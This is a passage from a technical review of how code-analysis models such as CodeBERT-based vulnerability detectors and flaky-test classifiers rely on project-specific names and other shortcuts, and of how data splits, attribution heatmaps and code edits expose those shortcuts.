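Kuleshov and colleagues' model includes such tokens. In it, a token is informative if its true frequency differs between the classes and uninformative if it doesn't. A few training examples aren't enough to tell the two apart. Suppose that 10,000 rare names each occur in three functions, that half of all functions are vulnerable, and that 20 of the names are dangerous calls whose functions are always vulnerable. All 20 will appear only in vulnerable functions, but so will about 1,250 of the others, by chance. Only about 1.6% of these names are real signs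 of danger, so suspicion is a reasonable starting point, but discarding them all would also discard the 20 dangerous calls.

Information from outside the labelled data can help distinguish `gets` from the prefix `qv`. The documentation for `gets` describes what the function does, while `qv` has no behaviour to document. Because `gets` is in a public library, a developer can also look for calls to it in projects outside the dataset and check whether they are vulnerable. CodeBERT was pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled code, so it may already have some of this information. For example, it may have learned to represent `gets` much like other input functions.

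Unlike renaming `qv_copy_name`, renaming `gets` to an unknown function produces a different program, and the new name doesn't show whether it is safe, so a large change in the logit would be reasonable. Replacing `gets(buf)` with `fgets(buf, 16, stdin)` is a more informative perturbation test. The new call can't overfill a 16-byte buffer, so a good detector's logit for "vulnerable" should fall.

### Whether names cause the failures on unseen projects

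Li and colleagues report that code models perform well on test data from the projects they were trained on but often perform poorly on other projects. They also find a strong correlation between Cond-Idf and the models' behaviour. From this they conclude that models learn spurious statistical cues unless training discourages it, and that these cues cause the failures. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but could have other causes.

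Cond-Idf multiplies how well a token predicts the label by a factor that is higher for tokens found in fewer projects, and the first factor could account for the correlation by itself. Any classifier that has learned its task will tend to give high scores to tokens that go with the label, including those that are proper evidence. Testing whether the number of projects matters would require comparing tokens that predict the label equally well but appear in different numbers of projects. Ordinary training does not directly favor the rarer token, since it rewards correct predictions regardless of which project an example came from, and a common token affects more of those predictions. Rare names may rank highly simply because many of them appear mostly with one label by chance.

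The attribution method could also contribute. If the embeddings of rare tokens tend to lie further from the blank embedding, integrated gradients could give those tokens larger scores even if they don't influence the prediction more in any useful sense. Repeating the measurement with a different blank input would help rule this out.

Even a proven reliance on names might not explain the whole drop on unseen projects, which can also differ in coding habits and in the proportion of vulnerable functions. For type inference with newer models, the answers may also have been in the training data. *Unmasking the Genuine Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets* (2025) found material from StatType-SO, a benchmark that has been on GitHub since 2017, in the training data of StarCoder2, an open model for code. The paper also introduced ThaliaType, a new benchmark that had never been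 public. Precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, fell by up to 59% on the new benchmark, and other leading models had similar drops.

A model that had memorised the answers to the old benchmark would do worse on the new snippets whether or not it relied on project-specific names. The new snippets may also be harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorisation. Memorisation can also affect tests on separate projects, because a project that is absent from the labelled training examples may still have been in the model's pretraining code. The test would then make the model look better at handling new code than it is.

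Intervening in training is a better way to investigate cause than comparing scores. Li and colleagues did this with batch partition regularization (BPR), which uses logical relations among training examples to influence what the model learns. For instance, two functions that both fail to release memory are logically related even if they share no names.

They compared it with four existing techniques. Reweighting makes some training examples count for less, typically those a shortcut can solve. A product of experts trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, which pushes the main model to use evidence the biased one misses. Gradient reversal trains the network to make some information, such as which project the code came from, hard for a second classifier to recover. Adversarial training adds examples altered to mislead the model. Li and colleagues tested BPR by adding it to gradient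 reversal and to adversarial training.

According to the 2024 abstract, the overall framework can improve results both on unseen projects and on inputs altered to mislead the model, without a loss on familiar projects. The first version's results show the effect of adding BPR to each of the two existing techniques, gradient reversal and adversarial training. On altered inputs, adding BPR raised the score by 1.2 to 2.0 points. On unseen projects, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.2, which is small enough to be random variation between training runs. Any real improvement on unseen projects in that version must therefore have come almost entirely from the two existing techniques.

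If private names were the main reason for the failures, and BPR made the model rely on them less, performance on unseen projects should have risen noticeably. Perhaps the existing techniques had already removed most of the reliance that BPR could remove, or perhaps BPR did reduce the reliance and the remaining errors had other causes. Retraining CodeBERT with every self-defined name replaced by a neutral placeholder would test more directly whether private names caused the failures. But it would also remove useful names such as `path`, so a lower score on unseen projects wouldn't rule them out.

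## Flaky-test classifiers and the effect of separating projects

A flaky test is an automated software test that can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. For example, a test that starts a download, waits one second and checks that the file has arrived will fail whenever the network is slow. Developers usually find flaky tests by running them many times, which takes a lot of computing time, so researchers have trained classifiers to recognise them from the source code alone. These classifiers help in studying codebase-specific reliance because researchers have tested the same model on the same data both with projects mixed across the training and test sets and with projects kept separate.

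### The vocabulary of flaky tests

Pinto, Miranda and colleagues proposed in *What is the Vocabulary of Flaky Tests?* (2020) that flaky tests share a vocabulary. They collected 1,403 known flaky tests from Java projects and an equal number of tests that had given the same result in 100 runs. They reduced each test to a set of words, splitting names such as `getStatus` into "get" and "status" while also keeping the full name. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.95 on a random split.

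To find the most useful words, they calculated information gain, the amount by which knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$\text{gain}(t) = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label}\mid t)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit when the two labels are equally common. "Job" ranked first, with a gain of 0.205 bits, because it occurs in 524 flaky tests and four non-flaky tests. "Table" came second, occurring in 406 flaky tests and eight non-flaky tests. Pinto and colleagues suggest that such words mark tests that wait for work done elsewhere. One of their examples starts and aborts jobs within a ten-second limit, and another needs a database table to come online.

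Information gain describes the dataset, so it doesn't show which words the random forest used. A much simpler clue to a test's label is the project it comes from. Oozie, a program that manages jobs for the data-processing system Hadoop, supplies 856 of the 1,403 flaky tests, and Hadoop supplies another 305. The non-flaky tests came from a pool of 62,979, in which Oozie has only 729 and Hadoop 4,475. If the sample reflected those proportions, it would contain about 16 non-flaky tests from Oozie and 100 from Hadoop. A program that labelled every test from these two projects "flaky" and all others "non-flaky" would then have an F1 of about 0.87. This is an estimate, because the researchers also matched the two groups by length.

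Seven of the top 20 features, including "oozie", "coord" and "workflow", occur in the flaky tests of a single project and in no stable test. These seven would also score highly on Cond-Idf. Even "job" occurs only in Oozie and Hadoop.

Later tests of the method fit this explanation. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication that used different projects for training and testing and got an accuracy of only 0.48. In another replication, which tested on newer versions of the same projects, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction) fell by up to 21%.

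### A local word with a real cause

A word can be specific to one codebase and still indicate a real source of flakiness. Berndt, Nochta and Bach (2023) repeated the experiment on a large commercial database system in *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA*. The strongest word was "virtual", which occurred in 422 of the 652 flaky tests in one dataset and in 24 of 652 sampled stable tests.

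In SAP HANA's tests, "virtual" usually refers to virtual tables, which access data on a remote system. Remote systems can be slow or unavailable, so the word is a reasonable warning sign of flakiness. Other words near the top of the list include `doquery2` and `sameresults`, a function and a parameter that the same group of tests uses. These words indicate the same risk, but only within SAP HANA.

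The researchers calculate that labelling every test with "virtual" as flaky would be right about 95% of the time. That figure depends on the sample having equal numbers of flaky and stable tests. The full dataset has 34,311 stable tests, and if "virtual" is as common among them as among the sample's stable tests, about 1,260 contain it. The rule would then be right only about 25% of the time.

CodeBERT reached an F1 of 0.99 on this dataset, for which SAP had run every test 100 times on one build. Its F1 was 0.82 on a year of results from ordinary development. The team didn't deploy its models. It expected their accuracy to fall as the code changed, and developers couldn't act on the main warning because they have to test virtual tables. The models didn't need to work on other companies' code, so relying on SAP's own vocabulary was not a fault in itself.

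### FlakyLens and its most important tokens

Flakify, a version of CodeBERT trained to detect flaky tests, appeared in 2022 with an F1 of 0.98 on one benchmark. Rahman, Dutta and Shi (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Flaky Test Classification*, found two kinds of fault in how such classifiers were evaluated. First, the cross-validation leaked data. Each round should start with a fresh copy of the model, but Flakify's code kept training the same copy, so in later rounds the model had already learned from the tests used to evaluate it. Second, the datasets misrepresented how common flaky tests are.

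Rahman and colleagues built a more realistic dataset, FlakeBench, with 280 flaky tests and 8,294 tests that had given consistent results in 100 runs. The flaky tests came from an earlier collection, FlakyCat, which sorts them by cause. Correcting both faults lowered the existing approach's F1 from 81.82% to 56.62%. The researchers' own classifier, FlakyLens, reached 65.79%. It is also based on CodeBERT, but its training gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify.

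These scores are for naming the cause of flakiness, which is harder than detecting it. Hoque and Ahmed (2026), in *NeuroFlake*, list the F1 for each category, in percent, alongside their own classifier:

| Category | Flakify | FlakyLens | NeuroFlake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an asynchronous task | 42.80 | 58.37 | 62.94 |
| Concurrency | 29.62 | 35.92 | 41.51 |
| Time | 72.55 | 72.73 | 76.92 |
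| Unordered collections | 39.15 | 73.63 | 69.70 |
| Dependence on test order | 54.70 | 64.35 | 65.80 |
| Not flaky | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.98 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories, so the near-perfect score in the last row raises it considerably. FlakyLens averages 61.0% on the five flaky categories alone. Its six scores in the table average 67.5%, not the published 65.79%. Using 67.5% would reduce NeuroFlake's lead from 3.55 points to about two.

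Rahman and colleagues also scored every token to find which mattered most for each category. Their abstract mentions only "attribution scores computed per code token", which could describe many methods, so the results can't be counted as evidence about Grad-CAM. They then used the most important tokens to alter the tests, and accuracy fell by as much as 18.37 percentage points. Hoque and Ahmed describe the losses as falls in F1, with 18.37 points lost from inserting dead code and 10.98 from renaming variables.

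Dead code is code that never runs. A call such as `Thread.sleep(100)`, which pauses a program, can make a test flaky if the pause is sometimes too short, but the same call has no effect inside a `while(false)` block. If inserting this block changes the prediction from "not flaky" to "asynchronous wait", the classifier is responding to the words in the code rather than to what the program does.

Shanto Rahman's *Research Statement* describes FlakyLens's attributions as pinpointing the regions of code that cause failures. The dead-code result is a reason for caution, because a token in dead code can strongly affect the prediction, and so correctly receive a high attribution score, without being able to cause any failure.

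`Thread.sleep` is not codebase-specific either, since any Java project can call it. Some of the variable names that affect predictions may also be common. In one of Hoque and Ahmed's examples, replacing names such as `nanoStart` and `bcryptTime` in a speed test with meaningless ones changes the prediction from "time" to "not flaky", even though the test still calls `System.nanoTime()`, which is the real evidence for the "time" label. A classifier can carry shortcuts like these from one project to another.

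### Filtering out local words

NeuroFlake is designed to keep codebase-specific tokens out of part of its input. It combines a neural network with a list of words statistically linked to each category, and the list includes only words that occur in at least three training projects. In Pinto and colleagues' data, this rule would remove "oozie", but it would also remove "job". Hoque and Ahmed acknowledge that the rule may discard useful words from particular frameworks. The rule doesn't apply to the neural network, which reads the full source code and can learn any codebase-specific name in it.

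To reduce the effect of misleading words, they also trained a version on tests with renamed variables and dead code. On altered tests unlike those in training, its F1 fell by an average of 4.3 points for renaming and 5.6 for dead code. Their table gives 6.61 for dead code because it counts a gain on concurrency as a loss. When they made both changes at once, F1 fell by 8.1 points.

This version scored 64.84% on unaltered tests, compared with 69.34% for ordinary NeuroFlake. Removing the word list reduced the score further, to 60.26%, but the losses from renaming and dead code stayed about the same. The altered training examples therefore probably contributed more to robustness than the three-project filter.

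### The same detector with projects mixed and separated

Gültekin and colleagues measured the effect of project separation on detectors that only decide whether a test is flaky. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026), they first repeated Flakify's original evaluation, then fixed the leak and finally separated the projects:

| Evaluation of Flakify | IDoFT, weighted F1 | FlakeFlagger, F1 for flaky tests |
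|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Leak fixed, projects mixed | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Leak fixed, projects separated | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Always answering "flaky" | 0.80 | 0.14 |

IDoFT and FlakeFlagger are public datasets. Flakify's developers published the first figure for FlakeFlagger. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for flaky and stable tests, weighting each by how common that type of test is. On unseen projects, Flakify was no better than a program that gives the same answer every time. The last two FlakeFlagger figures are averages over projects and the others are averages over folds, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.07 does not exactly measure the effect of separating projects.

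Another weakness of IDoFT is that its "stable" tests are flaky tests that developers have since repaired, so a classifier can learn to recognise the repair. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues found an extreme case in the project junit-quickcheck, where nearly all the stable tests contain the line `Enums.iterations = 0`. Checking for that line alone gives an F1 of 0.96 within the project. The line prevents the flakiness by resetting a counter that would otherwise keep its value between runs. A high attribution score on `iterations` could therefore be faithful to the model and point to the cause of the flakiness, but the token would be useless for judging tests in other projects.

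Gültekin and colleagues built the dataset C-IDoFT to remove this shortcut. They kept 1,319 of IDoFT's flaky tests, all confirmed by developers, and replaced the repaired tests with 53,149 that gave the same result in all 500 runs. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 500 runs, so few of the supposedly stable tests should be that flaky under the same conditions.

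They then trained two versions of CodeBERT, Flakify+ and FlakyLens+, which follow the training methods of the original classifiers. The table gives the F1 for flaky tests:

| Dataset and split | Flakify+ | FlakyLens+ | Always answering "flaky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-IDoFT, random folds | 0.746 | 0.686 | 0.047 |
| C-IDoFT, projects separated | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| FlakeBench, projects separated | 0.984 | 0.967 | 0.063 |

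Flakify+ found 64% of C-IDoFT's flaky tests with random folds but 2% with projects separated. The random evaluation had somewhat more training data because it used ten folds and the project-separated one used four, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The last column is a useful check because F1 depends heavily on how common flaky tests are. If their share is $p$, a program that always answers "flaky" has a precision of $p$ and finds every flaky test, so

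$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In C-IDoFT, the proportion of flaky tests, $p$, is about 0.024, so a classifier that labels every test flaky gets an F1 of 0.047. In the original IDoFT, $p$ is about 0.85 and the same classifier gets 0.92, so an F1 above 0.9 there doesn't show that a detector has learned anything. On unseen projects in C-IDoFT, Flakify+ got a weighted F1 of 0.958 while missing nearly every flaky test, and a classifier that labels every test stable would score about the same.

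### Why FlakeBench gives the opposite result

On FlakeBench, the same detectors found 261 of 263 flaky tests in projects they had never seen; 17 others were too long for the model. Gültekin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Most FlakeBench projects contain only one flaky test, so a detector gains little from learning what one project's flaky tests have in common and has to learn signs that many projects share. C-IDoFT has a median of 13 flaky tests per project, and with random folds, when one of them is in the test data, most of that project's flaky tests are in the training data.

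The choice of flaky tests also differs. FlakyCat includes a test only if the cause of its flakiness was recognisable from the developer's repair, and FlakeBench keeps categories that are often visible in the code, such as relying on the order of an unordered collection. IDoFT includes tests whose flakiness is caused by code outside the test. In the junit-quickcheck example, the test calls a function that changes the counter, but that function is defined in another file.

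Berndt, Kessel and colleagues tried to find out how often the test code contains enough information to tell that a test is flaky. Two reviewers rated 50 flaky tests from IDoFT on how likely a competent Java developer would be to call each one flaky, from 1 (very likely) to 5 (very unlikely). Tests whose repair changed an assertion averaged 2.2, while those whose repair reset a variable averaged 3.9. The reviewers knew that every test was flaky and could look up the repair, so developers without that information would probably do worse.

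Gültekin and colleagues found a similar problem in tests that operate a whole web application. Even with the test code and the logs of passing and failing runs, they could identify a cause for only 36 of 86 flaky tests. A detector that reads only the code could not be expected to recognise many of the other 50 for the right reason.

FlakeBench may also be easy for reasons unrelated to flakiness. Rahman and colleagues excluded stable tests that shared a test class with a known flaky test, which removed some of the most similar examples. C-IDoFT, in contrast, takes its stable tests from the same modules as its flaky ones. FlakeBench's flaky tests also came from an existing collection, while its stable tests were newly extracted, so the two groups could differ in formatting or age.

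Two other results make this explanation plausible. A plain CodeBERT model that Hoque and Ahmed trained on FlakeBench had an F1 of 0 for four of the five causes, but 100% for stable tests. It could apparently distinguish flaky tests from stable ones, but could hardly distinguish the causes. If it had recognised flaky tests by signs such as `Thread.sleep` or an unordered collection, it should have separated the causes with some success.

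Berndt, Kessel and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, and one specialised in code, Qwen3-Coder-480b, on FlakeBench without training them on the task. GPT-OSS had the best MCC, 0.17. It found 53% of the flaky tests, but about nine in ten of the tests it flagged were stable. It also had the best MCC on IDoFT, 0.27, with six worked examples in the prompt. Much stronger models are now available and may do better. Still, the gap between an F1 of 0.984 for a small trained detector and at most 0.18 for these much larger models suggests that training on FlakeBench teaches something other than how to reason about flakiness.

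Gültekin and colleagues don't treat the FlakeBench result as evidence that detectors work in general. They recommend comparing detectors with a simple model that uses only token counts. If that model also scored near 0.98, token counts alone would be enough to separate the two groups.

### What the split and the scores can each miss

The fall from 0.746 to 0.035 on C-IDoFT shows that the detector's success depended on having seen other tests from the same project. Attribution scores could not have shown this, because a detector that relies on private names may also have learned enough general signs of flakiness to work on unseen projects.

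If a tool will run only on projects it was trained on, the random-fold score may be closer to its real performance, as long as the test set doesn't contain copies of training examples or information from the future.

The detector may have learned private names, near-copies of the same test or a shared way of writing tests from each project, and the split doesn't show which. Attribution scores could help if a researcher trained one detector with a project's other tests and another without them, then compared the scores for the same flaky test. A private name that ranks highly only in the first detector would be a good candidate for renaming. With Grad-CAM, the comparison would be less reliable in a late layer of CodeBERT, where the score at a name may reflect other tokens. The two detectors might also differ because of random variation in training.

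A project-disjoint split can't reveal shortcuts that all the projects share. A classifier would score high on FlakeBench's unseen projects even if the flaky and stable tests differed mainly in how researchers had collected them. Token scores might expose this by repeatedly highlighting punctuation or other irrelevant details. Adding dead code to tests can expose more ordinary shared shortcuts, such as treating every `Thread.sleep` as a sign of flakiness.

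Some shortcuts leave a token heatmap almost nothing to highlight. Flakify's preprocessing keeps only statements associated with certain known problems in test code, which leaves many tests with an empty body. Gültekin and colleagues found that damaged data had emptied another 36 tests in one project, adyen-java-api-library. After they restored those tests, 32 of the 35 stable training examples had empty bodies and none of the 36 flaky ones did. The F1 of a third detector, FlakyXBert, rose from 0.31 to 0.94 on this project, which it could have achieved just by checking whether a test was empty. A heatmap of an empty test could mark only the test's name, a few keywords and the brackets, although the decisive clue was the missing code.

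## Vulnerability detectors and the lines they highlight

Some vulnerability datasets record which lines of a function are flawed, so researchers can compare the lines an attribution method highlights with the lines a good detector ought to use. If a detector correctly labels a function "vulnerable" but the highlights fall on the project's private names, the detector may have learned a shortcut, or the attribution method may have highlighted the wrong code.

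Datasets often take their labels from the fix, so the line labelled as flawed can depend on how the developer fixed the code. One developer might fix `qv_copy_name`, the C function from earlier, by allocating more memory, and another by limiting the copy. The labelled line would be the `malloc` line in the first case and the `strcpy` line in the second. A detector that used the unlabelled line would appear to have missed the flaw.

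### Ten attribution methods on seven detectors

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten attribution methods on seven detectors. Three of the detectors are recurrent networks that read code as a sequence of tokens. The other four convert code into a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, such as statements, and whose edges connect pieces that affect each other. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's features using those of its neighbours, then combines the nodes to make a prediction.

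Grad-CAM was one of the five methods for the graph detectors. It works as it does on images, with nodes in place of grid cells. Two of the detectors, ReVeal and IVDetect, add up the final features of all nodes before classifying the function. Every node then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients across nodes loses no information. A node's score may still partly reflect neighbouring code. Devign, a third detector, has a convolutional layer after the graph layers, so its gradients can differ between nodes.

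The code came from SARD, a public collection of test programs with known flaws, and BigVul, which contains real functions with publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Cheng and colleagues examined only functions that a detector had correctly labelled "vulnerable". They measured fidelity by removing the highest-scoring tokens or nodes and recording how far the predicted probability of "vulnerable" fell. They also measured coverage:

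$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|E\cap F|}{|F|}$$

where $E$ is the set of highest-scoring tokens or nodes and $F$ is the set in the flawed lines. They calculated this separately for the lines that trigger a flaw and the lines that a developer changed to fix it. BigVul has labels only for the fix.

Explanations with high fidelity often had poor coverage of the lines changed by the fix. For example, removing the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest for the detector SySeVR on SARD lowered the probability by 0.86 on average. Those seven covered only 21% of the tokens in the changed lines, compared with 15% for a random choice and 86% for the best possible choice.

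Grad-CAM covered the triggering lines best of the graph methods, reaching about 80% on the detector DeepWuKong, though it did worse on ReVeal. DeepLIFT had higher fidelity than Grad-CAM on all four graph detectors, but it covered fewer triggering lines than random selection on DeepWuKong and ReVeal. For ReVeal's and Devign's detections on BigVul, all five graph methods covered the fixed lines less well than random selection did.

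Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results: the attribution methods select unimportant features, and the detectors have learned irrelevant artifacts.

### A bad explanation or a bad model

Suppose a heatmap of `qv_copy_name` highlights the name and ignores `strcpy`. The heatmap may have correctly exposed a flaw in the detector, its reliance on `qv`, or it may be wrong about a detector that relies on `strcpy`. The highlights alone can't distinguish these cases. A heatmap that highlights `strcpy` isn't conclusive either, because an unfaithful method could produce it for a detector that relies on `qv`.

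Cheng and colleagues don't assess the relative importance of the two faults, but two of their experiments help to separate them. In one, they retrained detectors on pairs of SARD functions that differed mainly in the lines changed by the fix. The retrained ReVeal was about as accurate as the original on the two types of flaw they used. Grad-CAM's top seven nodes covered 68% of the fixed lines, up from 40%, and 40% of the triggering lines, down from 61%. The Grad-CAM calculation was the same both times, so the change came from the model. Grad-CAM therefore responds to what a detector has learned, but the experiment doesn't show that either heatmap was accurate. On IVDetect, coverage of the fixed lines rose only from 85% to 89%.

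The other experiment used no attribution method. For each of six types of flaw, the researchers took 100 correctly detected SARD functions and repaired them in ways absent from the training data. For example, one function copied too much text from a 50-character buffer. SARD's own repair enlarges the buffer to 100 characters, while one of the new repairs copies only 50 characters. The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the new repairs as safe, at least 55 percentage points below their accuracy on the original repairs. They had apparently learned what SARD's usual repairs look like, so on this dataset the fault clearly lay in the models.

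Cheng and colleagues also found a shortcut in the placeholders meant to hide names. DeepWuKong replaces variable names with labels such as `VAR1` and `VAR2`, and its preprocessing sometimes numbered the same variables differently in the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. When they changed the numbering in one example, the detector misclassified both versions. Replacing private names with placeholders can therefore introduce a spurious clue.

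In another study, the explanation was at fault. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, trained three versions of CodeT5+, a transformer for code: one on BigVul functions in their original form, one on functions in a uniform format, and one on functions already split into tokens. On the original test code, the versions scored 95%, 83% and 60% respectively in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable functions a detector finds and the share of safe functions it clears. Guessing scores 50%.

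The researchers ranked the lines of known vulnerable functions by the attention their tokens receive in the model's first layer. With all three versions, a flawed line ranked first in 38.67% of functions and in the top five in 71.82%. If the ranking is equally good for an accurate detector and one that is little better than guessing, we can't learn much from it about how either one classifies functions.

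### Comments in LineVul's training data

LineVul is a vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) used a version of integrated gradients to look for biases in BigVul, LineVul's training data. They added up the token scores in each line and counted every line with a positive total as contributing to the prediction.

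LineVul found 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set, and 62% of the flawed lines in those functions had positive totals. The abstract says that 43% of the correct predictions rested on dataset biases, while the results section gives 38%, which is the share of flawed lines without a positive total. But a function can have several flawed lines, and a detector may need only one of them. The 62% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all lines had positive totals. If half did, about 50% of randomly chosen lines would too.

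LineVul also reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, and Al Debeyan and colleagues found that 69% of BigVul's flawed lines come after that point. No attribution method can highlight a line the model never received, so a line may be missed because of this limit rather than a fault in the model's predictions or the attribution method.

At least one comment line had a positive total in 39% of the correct detections. Comments can't make code vulnerable, but they can contain developers' names and other words that identify a project. The researchers removed all comments, added the repaired versions of vulnerable functions as safe examples, and dropped any vulnerable function whose fix had changed only its comments. After these changes, LineVul's F1 rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of flawed lines with positive totals rose from 62% to 68%.

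This gain doesn't show that LineVul transfers better to new code. The 0.96 was measured on the cleaned dataset, which has 7,716 vulnerable functions instead of 10,900. Functions whose fix changed only comments were probably never vulnerable, so removing them would raise the score of any sensible detector. The researchers also kept LineVul's original split and did not test on separate projects or another dataset. Removing comments takes out one source of project-specific words but leaves variable and function names.

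Other evidence suggests that a high score on BigVul is a poor guide to performance on new projects. Imgrund and colleagues tested a BigVul-trained LineVul on vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian, and its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. To find out whether the cleaning helps, researchers would have to train LineVul on both versions of BigVul and test both models on the same unseen projects.

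### Detection Alignment

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, propose a measure called Detection Alignment. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals so that each line $l$ has a relevance $r_l$ between 0 and 1. Their measure compares these values with the known flawed lines $G$. It simplifies to

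$$\text{DA}=\frac{\sum_{l\in G} r_l}{|G|+\sum_{l\notin G} r_l}$$

A heatmap scores 1 if every flawed line has a relevance of 1 and every other line has 0. If a function has one flawed line with a relevance of 0.6, and the other lines have a total relevance of 1.4, the score is 0.6/2.4 = 0.25. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses score 0.

The researchers trained three transformers on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. They used attention, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, but not Grad-CAM. The table shows the results for two of the training sets:

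| Training data | Model | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, AttnLRP | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

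Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without flaws drive most of the predictions. But they give no score for a random heatmap, and the measure is low even for a heatmap that treats all lines equally. According to Al Debeyan and colleagues, the median share of flawed lines in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%. In a 100-line function with seven flawed lines, a heatmap that gave every line a relevance of 0.5 would score 3.5/53.5, or about 0.07. Most of the scores in the table are slightly higher than that.

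The models trained on Devign, a dataset that shares its name with the detector, had about the same F1 on the BigVul test set as a program that always answers "vulnerable". That F1 is about 0.11, because about 5.6% of the functions in the test set are vulnerable. Yet these models' alignment was similar to that of the BigVul-trained models or better. Alignment is therefore weak evidence that a detector can distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

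It also doesn't separate missed functions from misplaced highlights. A detector that found a tenth of the vulnerable functions and highlighted their flawed lines perfectly would average only 0.1. Some flawed lines may also have been cut off, because 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were too long for the models.

In one example, the flawed line calls `strcpy`, but a later call to `memcpy` is highlighted more strongly. The model is a CodeBERT trained on Devign, where `strcpy` occurs in 36 vulnerable functions and `memcpy` in 766. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. To confirm this, they would need to know how often `memcpy` occurs in safe functions. If they are right, this shortcut isn't codebase-specific.

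### Removing the flaw

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unreliable explanations by editing the code. The detector's prediction should stay the same when an edit preserves the flaw and change to "safe" when an edit removes it. For example, if a program reserves 10 bytes for ten integers that need 40, reserving 9 bytes preserves the flaw and reserving 40 removes it.

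They tested five detectors on ten types of flaw in SARD. On average, only about 2% of the edits that preserved the flaw changed the prediction, but about 84% of the edits that removed it left the prediction at "vulnerable". The table shows how often the detectors responded correctly for two types of flaw:

| Detector | Buffer too small: flaw kept | Buffer too small: flaw removed | Use of freed memory: flaw kept | Use of freed memory: flaw removed |
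|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 99% | 32% | 100% | 1% |
| ReVeal | 100% | 0% | 98% | 36% |
| DeepDFA | 98% | 0% | 96% | 12% |
| LineVul | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 100% | 0% | 94% | 44% |

The near-perfect results for preserved flaws are not evidence that the detectors understand them, because a program that always answers "vulnerable" would score 100%. For all ten types of flaw, LineVul never changed its prediction when the flaw was removed. If a heatmap of one of these predictions highlighted the flawed line, it would match the label but mislead readers about how the detector made its prediction. However, Das and colleagues counted only changes in the predicted class, so the flaw may still have had an effect on the logit that was too small to change the class.

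When the researchers replaced names with placeholders, LineVul's precision fell by 68 percentage points, while its recall, the share of vulnerable functions it finds, barely changed. It labelled many more safe functions as vulnerable, so the original names must have helped it recognise safe code.

The function names in SARD could explain both results. Two of the vulnerable functions that Cheng and colleagues print are called `bad` and `badSink`. If LineVul had learned to associate such names with vulnerability, it would still classify a repaired function called `bad` as vulnerable. Repairing and renaming a function at the same time would test this explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report doing so.

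They also found that DeepWukong and ReVeal may have learned to treat conditions that can never be true as a sign of a repair, a shortcut that doesn't depend on names. In 326 SARD files, the fix involves such a condition, for example `if(5!=5)`. Adding `if(0==1) return;` to the start of each function doesn't change what the code does, but it reduced recall by 29 points for DeepWukong and 21 for ReVeal. DeepDFA, which uses only information about how data moves through a program, was almost unaffected.

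### Rewriting the code in another style

Imgrund and colleagues used edits to estimate how much a detector's accuracy depends on spurious features. They rewrote BigVul's test functions in nine ways that should not affect whether the code is vulnerable. Four applied a standard formatting style and the others changed names or disguised the code. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of these versions, in percent:

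| Test code | ReVeal | CodeT5+ | LineVul | LineVul trained on uniformly formatted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 83.6 |
| Google's formatting style | 63.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Variables renamed, comments removed | 62.3 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| Disguised, including extra statements | 50.5 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 57.3 |

LineVul lost 34 points when only the spacing and line breaks were changed. Projects often format their code automatically, so layout can identify a codebase as reliably as a private name. Someone searching a heatmap for rare names would miss this shortcut. Das and colleagues found almost no effect from changing the indentation of SARD code, which suggests that the shortcut depends on the dataset as well as the detector.

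The last column shows the effect of names more clearly, because that version of LineVul relied less on formatting. Renaming the variables and removing the comments lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 55.8%. Not all of this loss is due to spurious reliance, because variable names can also contain useful information, as Imgrund and colleagues point out.

To summarise the damage for each detector, they average its accuracy over the original and rewritten versions, giving more weight to versions that a language model considers likely. The confounding effect is the relative change:

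$$c=\frac{\sum_a P(a)\,M_a-M}{M}$$

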